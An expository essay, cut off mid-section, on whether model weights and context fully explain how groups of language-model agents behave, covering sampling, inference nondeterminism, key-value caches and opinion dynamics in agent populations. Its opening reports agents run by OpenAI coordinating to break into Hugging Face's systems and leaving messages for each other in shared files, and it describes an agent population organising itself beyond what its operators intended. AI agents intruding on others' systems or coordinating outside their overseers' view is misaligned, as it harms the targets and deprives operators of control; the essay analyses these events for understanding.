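# Whether weights and context determine how language-model agents behave in groups, and whether such agents are agents

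## What weights, context and an agent loop are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next fragment. The software around it picks one fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. An agent is a program built on such a model that carries out the actions named in the model's output, such as opening a file or sending a message. Many agents now run side by side, and some exchange messages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running coordinated with one another as they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

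Events like that have revived a deflationary argument. A model's weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training, and its context, the text it receives, determine its output. Some people infer that a group of models holds nothing beyond weights and context, that anyone who has both can reproduce the group's way of working, and that it makes no sense to ask what the group is trying to do. Most of the terms in this argument need explaining before anyone can judge it.

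### One model call

A model does not work on letters or whole words. Software first cuts the text into tokens, fragments that may be a common word, a piece of a rarer one or a punctuation mark, and replaces each with a number. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Bolin is an engineer at the company). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. For tokens one can write this as

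$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n;\ \theta)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numerical parameters of the model, of which there are usually billions.

If the tokens so far spell "The capital of Australia is", the model might assign a probability of 0.93 to "Canberra", 0.04 to "Sydney" and the remainder to the rest of its vocabulary (these figures are made up). A sampling program then draws one token with those probabilities, usually "Canberra". If it draws "Sydney", that token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and an unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Whether the same input gives the same output twice depends on how the sampling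 program draws tokens and on any variation from the hardware.

Training sets the weights. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, divide training into three stages. The model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of web text. Engineers then adjust it on worked examples of following instructions, and finally adjust it again towards answers that people prefer. After that the weights normally stay fixed. A model in use can still pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. This happens inside the computation for that input, so the model may lose the skill when the examples are removed.

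The other ingredient, the context, is all the text and other input that the model receives when it produces an output, including its own earlier output. The user often types only a small fraction of it. According to Bolin, a request from Codex also includes a list of tools that the model may call, instructions written for the particular model, a description of which folders it may write to, and the current working directory. OpenAI's server adds a system message, whose content the user's copy of Codex does not control.

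A model call is one run of the model on one context, producing one output. A call doesn't change the model, so a second call can depend on the first only if some program puts a record of the first into the second call's context. Codex does this by sending the whole conversation again with every request.

### The agent loop

People use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* notes that some customers mean systems that run on their own for long periods, while others mean more scripted arrangements. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The word "goal" is itself disputed, so this section starts with the mechanics. The computer scientist Cal Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* reduces them to an ordinary program that repeatedly sends the model a prompt asking for the next action,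 then executes the action the model returns. This program is the agent loop.

For example, a user might ask an agent for the total in a file named march.csv. The context for the first model call contains instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and the model outputs a command to open the file. The loop runs the command, but the file doesn't exist, so the operating system returns an error. The loop adds the command and the error to the context. In the second call, the model processes this longer context and outputs a question to the user, "march.csv is missing, could you add it?" The user puts the file in the folder and replies. The loop adds the reply to the context, and in the third call the model again outputs a command to open the file. This time the command works, and the loop adds several hundred rows of figures to the context. In the fourth call, the model outputs the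 total.

All four calls used the same weights. If $c_k$ is the context at call $k$, $y_k$ the output and $r_k$ whatever came back from outside the model, then

$$c_{k+1} = c_k + y_k + r_k$$

with the plus sign meaning "followed by". The weights have a hand in $y_k$. They have none in whether march.csv exists, and that fact gets in through $r_k$.

Real systems depart from this formula in one respect. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, a limit called its context window, and a long run will reach it. According to Bolin, Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length. One of those items is encrypted and is meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of what went before, so someone following the run cannot always read the whole context.

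An instance is one running agent loop with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once, all with the same weights.

### How copies of one model come apart

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each alone on its own copy of a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. All thirteen started with the same files and surroundings, and their only task was to be curious. Every hour for thirty hours, the software wiped the context and reset the island. Only a folder survived, where the instances kept notes on what had happened and what they had found out.

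The thirteen instances did many of the same activities but ended with different records. Eight had climbed the island's highest point. Seven had noted that a block flies higher if thrown after jumping. Twelve had written down a combination of jumps and moves for getting onto the raised platforms. The other instance never recorded it, never stood on a platform, and spent most of its run arranging cubes into shapes, including a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat.

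Random token sampling is enough to start such a divergence, and the notes can then sustain it. Cloos and colleagues tested the role of the notes by editing them. Performance fell on the task that required a technique when they deleted the entries on it, and rose when they deleted a false belief that an instance had written down. At least some of what these instances had learned was therefore stored in text files, outside the weights, and could affect a model call only after an instance had read the files.

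Notes written by others can steer an instance, just as its own notes can. A shared store is any set of files, messages or other records outside the model that several instances can read and write. In a version of the march.csv example with no user, the instance leaves the note "march.csv wanted" in a folder that other instances use. A second instance, which has the file and is working on another job, lists the folder, and the note enters its context. Its next output may well be a command that copies the file across, even though no weights have changed and no person has relayed anything.

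In the simulated world that *TerraLingua* (2026) describes, when an agent occupies a square that holds a text, the text is added to the agent's prompt. Biologists call coordination through traces left in the surroundings stigmergy, and have long studied it in termites and other social insects. Talking in a group can also make initially identical agents differ in behaviour, expressed emotion and personality, according to work by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami that *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) summarises.

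Jones and Hauert (2026) describe the barest version in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*. They gave groups of three instances little more than an instruction to explore and play, a few tools, inboxes and a shared store of texts. Every cycle began with a fresh context. The store also decayed, with letters in older entries turning into noise and whole entries vanishing after about sixteen cycles. In a trial with two instances, the one running Kimi began its second cycle with no record of the first in its context. It retrieved its own name, found two stored texts and a message in its inbox, and produced a plan to continue "my creative work".

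Whether a message has any effect also depends on the reader's weights. Instances of Google's Gemini opened their inboxes far less often (24.8%) than instances of Claude (90.4%) or Kimi (81.7%). But groups with the same weights and instructions kept their records in different ways. Five of the hundred-cycle runs used two instances of Kimi and one of Gemini, with the same prompts. Three groups put their texts into a few large entries, one filed nearly everything under names that included the cycle number, and one made up hundreds of descriptive names and used the list of names as a kind of memory.

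### Designed groups and unplanned ones

Some groups of agents are designed. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) classifies the possible structures by whether planning happens in one central agent, among equals, or in some mixture. Newport explains that a designer would want a lead agent because a loop that runs for a long time accumulates so much text that it can confuse the model. The lead loop can give one step of the job to a second loop, which starts with a short, fresh context and returns only the result. Newport accurately calls this arrangement "a prompt management strategy".

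A designed group need not have a lead. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a group without one, in which agents in eight roles start on a schedule and coordinate through a shared board. Some look for faults in a program and post them, some write repairs, and others decide which repairs to accept. Nothing carries over from one run to the next except what is on the board.

Other groups form among runs that nobody meant to connect. Newport first described the OpenAI agents of July 2026 as lead loops with helpers. He corrected this on 1 September, writing that OpenAI had launched many hundreds of independent loops, which began leaving messages for each other in shared files and directory names. Unplanned groups can develop considerable structure. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a population of agents that organized itself in ways its operators had not intended. Within days,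 one agent was handing out much of the work, and there were separate workstreams, mailboxes, conventions for vetoes and cryptographic signatures.

The distinction between the two kinds is blurry. Jones and Hauert assigned no roles, yet the description of one of their tools mentioned agents "you can collaborate with". Similarly, Newport writes that the company in the OpenAI case had reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation. Even when nobody planned a group, how it behaves may depend heavily on what people put into its weights and contexts beforehand.

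### The argument in outline

With these terms in hand, the deflationary argument takes three steps.

1. Each output of a model depends only on the model's weights and its context.
2. A group of agents consists only of such outputs and their effects.
3. So weights and contexts explain what the group does, and anyone who supplies the same weights and contexts can copy it.

Newport comes close to the first two. He describes the OpenAI agents as loops and prompts, and he objects to presenting the combination as "a unified sentient entity with malicious intent". But he makes no claim about copying, and he calls the messages between unrelated loops the most unexpected part of the affair. Much of his objection rests on two other claims, that the reasoning a model writes out may not match how it arrived at its output, and that a model trained on stories about rogue AI tends to produce more of them.

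Step 1 is about a single model call, and people who disagree about groups can agree on it. Jones and Hauert, who argue that their agents developed a culture, say roughly that an agent's output can draw only on what the model learned in training and what is in its context window. Step 2 is about many calls, and there the phrase "and their effects" has to cover the error message, the folder, and the order in which two instances happen to look inside it.

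Step 3 then depends on which contexts one means. If it means the contexts at the start, the five groups with two Kimis and a Gemini are evidence against it, since the same weights and opening instructions led to three ways of keeping records. The claim is much safer if it means every context that every instance had at every moment, but the group itself produces most of that text, so nobody has it until the group has run. Ferrarotti and colleagues accept that the weights stay fixed and that agents adapt through context, but still hold that the behaviour of single agents cannot explain what happens in groups. Their view conflicts with the claim about starting contexts, at least if one studies each agent alone, but does not obviously conflict with the claim about all contexts.

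None of the three steps mentions goals. Concluding that a group or an instance has no goals requires a further premise, for example that a system has no goals of its own if a description of its parts accounts for everything it does. That premise might be true, but it is about what it is to have a goal, and facts about tokens, loops or shared folders don't establish it.

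## What determines a single model output

Step 1 of the deflationary argument, that each output of a model depends only on its weights and context, is false if it means that the same weights and context always give the same output. Because sampling is usually random, they determine only how probable each possible output is. With $\theta$ again for the weights, $x$ for the context and $y$ for the output, this distribution is

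$$p(y \mid x;\ \theta)$$

Getting one actual output from this distribution also takes some random draws. If $u$ stands for the draws, then

$$y = F(\theta, x, u)$$

where $F$ is the whole procedure: the computation inside the model, the sampling program and the program's settings. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe language models in this form. All the chance in the process sits in $u$, so anyone who has the weights, the context and the draws can work out the text.

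### Draws and temperature

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, set out how most current serving programs turn these scores into a token. The program draws a random number $g_i$ for each token $i$, multiplies it by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and adds the result to the token's logit $\ell_i$. The token with the highest total becomes the output:

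$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so sampling at temperature 1 selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it.

The earlier example used made-up probabilities of 0.93 for "Canberra" and 0.04 for "Sydney". Their natural logarithms, about −0.07 and −3.22, can serve as the logits. If the program draws −0.5 for "Canberra" and 3.0 for "Sydney", the totals at temperature 1 are −0.57 and −0.22, so it picks "Sydney". At temperature 0.5 the same draws are halved, the totals are −0.32 and −1.72, and the program picks "Canberra". At temperature zero the draws drop out of the formula, and the program always picks the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding. In theory it removes $u$, so the output depends only on $\theta$ and $x$.

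Another way to remove the chance is to keep the temperature and reuse the same random numbers for the draws. A program generates these random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same list. Cohere, which sells access to its models, lets customers choose the seed and tells them that the same seed will produce the same tokens until a model update invalidates it.

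Some services give customers less control. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, says that Claude Opus 4.7, the model on the simulated island, ignores any temperature the caller sets.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, collecting 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City".

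The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 again gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010.

People disagree about why the order changes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the many parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU), whose timing can vary. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and rejects it as incomplete. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time. The lab attributes the changes to batch size. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server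 is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce numbers with different last digits when the server is busy.

The lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, at least for this model on this setup. But the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

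Tiny rounding errors can change which token a model picks when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups, or about three of the competition's thirty problems. When the calculations used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation fell to zero.

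In some mixture-of-experts models, the output for one request also depends on what the other requests in its batch contain, not just on how many there are. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If each expert accepts a limited number of tokens, tokens from different requests compete for places. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, point out that such a model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single request. A token that loses its place may skip the expert or go to another one, as in the methods that *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes. Different weights then process the token, so the change in output need not be small. Mixture-of-experts models can be designed to avoid this dependence. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant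 kernels were enough to make its answers identical.

Strictly, then, Step 1 omits the conditions on the machine. Adding them as $e$ gives $y = F(\theta, x, u, e)$. If two instances of one model share a server, a request from one can change how a near tie in the other's output is resolved, although neither has read anything the other wrote. At least in the case of rounding, it is hard to see how this could be communication, since the second instance can learn nothing about the first from the changed digits. It is better to treat $e$ as more noise.

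Operators can also hold $e$ fixed, and the overhead of doing so is falling. *Vosti* (2026) lists the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and the Chinese company DeepSeek as having brought deterministic modes into production. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, explains that SGLang's version builds on the Thinking Machines work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, reports that its batch-invariant kernels add almost no overhead. *Detent* (2026), however, measured between 1.59 and 6.34 times the normal time per token for SGLang's deterministic mode, and between 2.83 and 10.3 times for vLLM's. Its proposed method stayed within 12% of normal speed on average.

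These modes work with random sampling too. *CoRun* (2026) reports running 32 prompts one at a time and then in a batch, at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed. The tokens were identical, and their probabilities matched exactly. The matching probabilities are much stronger evidence than the matching tokens, because the outputs were at most eight tokens long and the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens before diverging. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a larger test by the system's own developers, in which 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU matched bit for bit. Moving to another type of GPU changed the logits by about one part in ten million.

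The serving software can make a far bigger difference than any of this. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the sampling program from picking the most likely tokens, so that Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. They also mention an evaluation of companies that serve the openly available model Kimi K2, in which some services were only 61–72% similar to the reference version by a rough measure of how the model called tools. A full specification therefore has to include the program that runs the model as well as the weights and context.

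### Cached activations

While a model writes an answer, the server stores a key–value cache as well as the weights and the text. For each token, the model's layers compute lists of numbers called keys and values, which are used in the computation for later tokens. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains that the server caches these to avoid computing them again. The cache grows large on a long job, and one might suspect that an instance could use it as a private memory to keep something that its transcript doesn't show.

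It doesn't, because the weights and the text already determine everything in the cache. At each layer, a vector $h_t$ represents the token at position $t$, and the keys and values are

$$k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t$$

where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are part of the weights. At the bottom layer, $h_t$ comes from the token itself. At every higher layer it comes from the vectors one layer down, at the same position and earlier ones. Working up from the bottom, one can compute every number from the tokens and the weights.

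*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of six models with and without the cache. Each model wrote 30 tokens by greedy decoding under both conditions, and the tokens matched every time. In layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, recomputing a key also requires the token's position within the window, which a program can get by counting. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and the outputs were short, but the result follows from how these models are built, so it should hold for larger ones too. The one reservation is rounding, since Thinking Machines Lab notes that some software adds up cached and fresh numbers in a different order, so the last digits can depend on how much was in the cache.

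A model's key-value cache doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A model that reads a passage computes the same keys and values as if it had written the passage itself, apart from rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues rely on this to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Their checker takes a finished answer from the company's server, runs the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass, and computes which token it would have drawn at each position. With the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

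### Weights that change and memory that is not text

The formula so far assumes that $\theta$ is the same in every call and that $x$ contains anything a model retains from earlier calls. The first assumption has normally held for commercial models. In 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that tens of thousands of servers load the same model file, which is "immutable once loaded".

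A developer could do otherwise and have a program adjust the weights after every call, or even while the model reads. Research on this goes under names such as test-time training and continual learning. If $G$ is the update rule, then

$$\theta_{k+1} = G(\theta_k, x_k, y_k)$$

and instances that start as exact copies will drift apart in their weights as well as their contexts. To reproduce call 500, one would need the weights as they stood just before it, or would have to replay the 499 earlier updates in order. Ordinary training can do something similar more slowly, when a developer trains the next version of a model on records of what its instances did together.

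*AI identity is not tied to its model*, a forum post about agents on the social network Moltbook, predicts that continual learning would make agents more diverse. One commenter disagrees with most of the post and thinks that training settles nearly all of a model's values, but allows that weight updates during use might change this. Neither view is based on an experiment. The post's prediction is still reasonable, because updates during use would let each instance store what had happened to it in its weights as well as its context.

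The assumption about $x$ can fail if a system carries memory forward as numbers. A recurrent model, for instance, compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size and passes that state on. Other designs hand a vector to the next step where an ordinary model would hand over a token. With $m$ for these numbers,

$$(y_k, m_{k+1}) = F(\theta, x_k, m_k, u_k)$$

Whether $m$ is an independent memory depends on what else the system keeps. If it keeps the full text from which it computed $m$, anyone with the weights and that text can recompute $m$, and $m$ is no different from the cache. If it deletes the text, $m$ may hold information that exists nowhere else. An ordinary key–value cache would also become an independent memory if a program deleted the old text but kept the keys and values. The encrypted item that Codex keeps after compaction poses a related problem for outsiders.

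A program can also keep the text but discard parts of the cache to save space, so the transcript contains more information than the model had available. When Qasim and colleagues tried five methods of doing this, only 5–28% of the tokens still matched the normal output.

Step 1 still holds if its list is expanded to include the weights at that moment, the context, any numbers carried forward, the random draws and the conditions on the machine. But a person who has only the published weights and a transcript may be missing part of what determined the output.

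### Recording a call and running it again

Whoever runs an ordinary model can save every input to a call, rerun the call, and change one input while keeping the others the same. Cloos and colleagues did a version of this when they edited the notes of their island instances.

*AI identity is not tied to its model* holds that context determines a large part of an agent's values. The commenter first answered that values are about half pretraining and half later training, then conceded that talk of fractions "doesn't quite make sense". The concession seems right. The output depends on the weights and the context together, so there's no general answer to how much comes from each, just as there's none to how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. One can still ask how the output changes when one of them changes and the other is held fixed. In the commenter's example, Claude Opus 4.6 was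 placed in a long racist conversation that a less restricted model had helped to write. It refused to continue, although complying would have been the most natural continuation of the text. Giving the same conversation to other models would test whether the weights explain the refusal.

Researchers can also hold the draws fixed. In the Canberra example, the draws −0.5 and 3.0 produced "Sydney" at temperature 1. Suppose someone adds a sentence to the context that raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.99 and lowers the probability of "Sydney" to 0.005. With the same draws, the totals are now −0.51 and −2.30, so the model outputs "Canberra". Since nothing else changed, the added sentence caused the different output. With fresh draws, the difference could have been due to chance.

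*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to whole passages, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to produce altered versions of student writing. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that different sampling programs can produce exactly the same distribution $p(y \mid x;\ \theta)$ and still give different answers about what a model would have written in a different context. Answering such questions therefore requires knowing how the program makes its draws as well as the probabilities. A single replay is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, which takes many runs with different draws to establish. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic serving altogether and treats variability as central to what these models are.

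A model's operator can directly test a claim about why the model produced a particular output. If the claim is that a certain message in the context led the model to open a file, the operator can delete the message and run the call again with the same random draws. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person, because they can't record the complete state of a brain at the moment of a decision, let alone restore it and change one thing the person heard. The brain also changes with use, so a person who hears the same question twice answers it the second time with a slightly different brain, and probably remembers the first time. This is a difference in what experimenters can do, and whether something that computes a function can have goals is a separate question.

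## How the behaviour of a group follows from the responses of its members

Step 2 of the deflationary argument is that a group of agents consists only of model outputs and their effects. The formula for a single call covers the outputs. Covering the effects also requires a description of everything that one call can change and a later call can depend on.

### The joint state

Suppose a group has $n$ instances. At any moment each has its own context, $c_1$ to $c_n$. Around them is an environment $e$, which contains the shared store, the other files and programs that the instances can reach, and any messages that no instance has read yet. Together these make up the joint state:

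$$S = (c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n, e)$$

(For a single call, $e$ stood for the conditions on the machine. From here on it stands for the environment, and the machine conditions count as part of the random draws $u$.)

A model call updates $S$ in three steps. Some program selects an instance $i$ and runs the model on its context. The loop carries out the action in the output, which may change the environment and which returns a result $r$. The loop then adds the output and the result to that instance's context:

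$$y = F(\theta, c_i, u)$$
$$(e', r) = A(e, y, v)$$
$$c_i' = c_i + y + r$$

Here $A$ is whatever the operating system and other software do with the action, and $v$ is anything that arrives from outside, such as a user's reply.

In the earlier "march.csv wanted" example, leaving the note changes $e$ and $c_1$ but not $c_2$. The note enters $c_2$ only when the second instance lists the folder. Copying the file across then changes $e$ again. Neither instance changes the other's context except through $e$.

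One can write all three steps as a single update:

$$S_{k+1} = \Phi(S_k;\ \theta, i_k, u_k, v_k)$$

Applying it again and again gives the whole history of the group. So five things fix the group's course: the weights, the joint state at the start, the random draws, the order of the calls, and the inputs from outside. (If the weights changed during use, they would have to be part of $S$.)

Philosophers call this relation supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. If one group ends up with a leader and another doesn't, at least one of the five things must have differed. The reverse doesn't hold, since two groups can settle on the same file name even though their contexts differ in nearly every word.

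Step 2 is therefore true, but the environment and the order of the calls are not part of any agent's weights or context. Suppose two instances with the same weights are both told to take the one job on a shared board unless somebody has claimed it. Whichever instance runs first claims the job, and the other finds it taken. Reversing the order changes which instance does the job, even if the weights, starting contexts, board and random draws stay the same. The program that schedules the calls sets the order, so nobody could work out which instance does the job by studying the instances alone.

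Ferrarotti and colleagues describe interacting models with equations of the same kind. A model's next internal state depends on what it observes and on information from the other models, and that information depends on the states of all the models. Supervenience is compatible with their view that studying agents in isolation can't explain a group, because such a study leaves out what each agent reads from the others.

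### Forecasting without running the group

Supervenience doesn't give us a way to find out in advance what a group will do. Nobody knows the random draws beforehand, and computing the update for a thousand agents means running all of them.

A forecaster can try the shortcut of replacing each agent with its response function, which is the probability that the agent takes each action given what its context shows it. The forecaster can measure this function by giving a single agent the same prompt many times and counting how often it gives each answer. Step 1 of the argument suggests this might work. If the prompt in the test is identical to the prompt in the group, the probabilities are identical too, apart from noise. Researchers can't count on this with people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, as Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective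 Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*.

An invented rule shows how a response function determines what a group does. Every agent in a large group holds option A or option B. In each round, every agent checks the choices of two random members. If the two agree, the agent adopts their option, and if they don't, it draws another two. If $x$ is the share of the group that holds A, a pair agrees on A with probability $x^2$ and on B with probability $(1-x)^2$. So each agent adopts A with probability

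$$f(x) = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$$

In a very large group, the share holding A after the round is almost exactly $f(x)$. If 45% hold A at the start, the share falls to 40%, then 31%, 17% and 4%, and soon nobody holds A. If 55% hold A at the start, the share rises to 60%, then 69%, 83% and 96%, and soon everybody does. Each round squares the ratio of A-holders to B-holders, so a ratio below one shrinks towards zero and a ratio above one grows without limit.

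No agent in this group prefers A or B. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses each with probability one half. All the agents follow the same rule in both cases, so the different outcomes come from the share at the start, which is a fact about the joint state.

If exactly half of a finite group holds A, chance determines which option the group moves towards. With 100 agents, the share holding A after one round is typically about 5 percentage points away from one half. With 10,000 agents it is about half a point away, but a small gap roughly doubles each round, so the larger group reaches a clear majority a few rounds later. Chance can also overturn a small majority. If 9 of 20 agents start with A, A has about a 13% chance of holding the majority after one round. With 45 of 100 the chance is about 2%, and with 450 of 1,000 it is practically zero.

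Physicists studied rules like this before there were language models. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) reviews a model in which a few agents at a time form a discussion group and all adopt its majority opinion. In that model, too, the opinion everyone ends up with depends on whether the share of agents who start with a given opinion is above or below a threshold.

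### Majority following in real models

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured the response functions of ten language models in a similar setting. At each step, their program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions, and asked it to choose between two opinions that nothing favoured. If $m$ is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, nearly all the models chose the first opinion with a probability close to

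$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The number $\beta$, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses either option with equal probability. When the group is almost evenly split, the invented rule above behaves like a model with $\beta = 2$.

The same formula describes magnets, so the researchers could use results from physics. If $\beta$ is below 1, a small majority fades and the group stays divided. Above 1, a majority persists, but the group reaches full agreement quickly only if $\beta$ exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. This threshold rises with group size, while for most of the models $\beta$ fell as the group grew. Together, these effects give each model a critical group size, which was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and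 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers started with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B and split any group that failed to agree, until the remaining groups were small enough to reach agreement.

These opinions were arbitrary. For real topics a model usually leans one way, and De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias $h$ to the formula:

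$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

They fitted $\beta$ and $h$ for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. If $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, the theory predicts that a group can get stuck on the opinion that its members lean against. The bias has to be smaller than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

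For $\beta = 2$ this gives about 0.27. To test the boundary, the researchers started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups with a bias below the boundary tended to stay on that side, while groups with a bias above it moved to the favoured opinion.

In another experiment, the researchers added "stubborn" agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. On a pair of opinions about gender and sex, 35 stubborn agents made the group change sides, and it stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. The theory also predicted fairly well how many stubborn agents were needed to make a group change sides.

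De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues describe the lasting change as collective memory. The prompts contained no history, not even the agent's own last opinion, and the weights never changed. The only trace of the stubborn agents was the list of current opinions, which the program kept and showed to each agent in turn. In the joint state, the memory was in $e$. "Memory" is a reasonable word for it, if it isn't taken to mean that anything in the group recalls the episode.

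### Agents with a short memory

An agent that remembers earlier rounds is harder to measure, because its response depends on its history. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) made this manageable by describing at most the agent's last five rounds in each prompt. Their agents played the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and both score points if the words match. Each round has four possible outcomes (two words for the agent, two for its partner), so there are $1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1{,}365$ possible memories. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each word for every possible memory. They could then simulate huge groups without running the model again, and in smaller tests the simulations closely matched groups of real agents.

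For very large groups they used a mean-field equation, a formula that treats each agent as meeting a random draw from the whole population. If $s_a$ is the share of agents with memory $a$, then

$$\text{rate of change of } s_a = \sum_{b,\,c} s_b\, s_c\, T(b, c \to a) \;-\; s_a$$

where $T(b, c \to a)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $b$ has memory $a$ after playing one with memory $c$. The sum counts agents arriving at memory $a$ and the last term counts agents leaving it.

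Group size mattered in much the same way as in the invented example. In small groups, early accidents often decided which word won. In larger groups one word won more and more reliably. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups of four increasing sizes settled on the eventual favourite in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100% of the runs that reached agreement. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. All these games start in the same state, with every memory empty, and a large enough group moves from there in the same direction every time. (The favourite isn't always the word that a single agent with an empty memory prefers.)

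In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' measured responses the same and changed only which agents could meet. When any agent could meet any other, 1,000 simulated GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "she" in 95% of runs, and larger groups always did. When each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours, "he" won in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with 100,000. Such reversals were rare, as the same word won most runs whatever the network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement. But sparse networks made agreement take up to twelve times as long, and in one case they produced agreement that did not occur when any agent could meet any other.

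That last case depended on the same neighbours meeting repeatedly. The mean-field equation assumes random partners, so it can't be relied on alone. The measured responses were still sufficient, because simulating them on the actual network gave the right kind of result. A forecaster therefore needs both the response function and the network, which is part of the environment.

### Cascades on a network

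Passaro and colleagues could use one response function for every agent because a prompt in the naming game never includes the number of neighbours an agent has. Baumann and Starnini used prompts that include this number in a simulation of 1,000 agents on a social network, all running the small open model mistral:7b. Each prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated that $m$ of the $k$ accounts it followed supported the post. The agent had to answer YES or NO to whether it would reshare the post.

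A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. In each round, the program asked agents that had not yet shared the post whether they would, but only if the number of their contacts who had shared it had grown. An agent that answered NO could be asked again later, but its prompt contained no record of the earlier answer. Agents could not undo a share, and the cascade ended when a round brought no new sharers.

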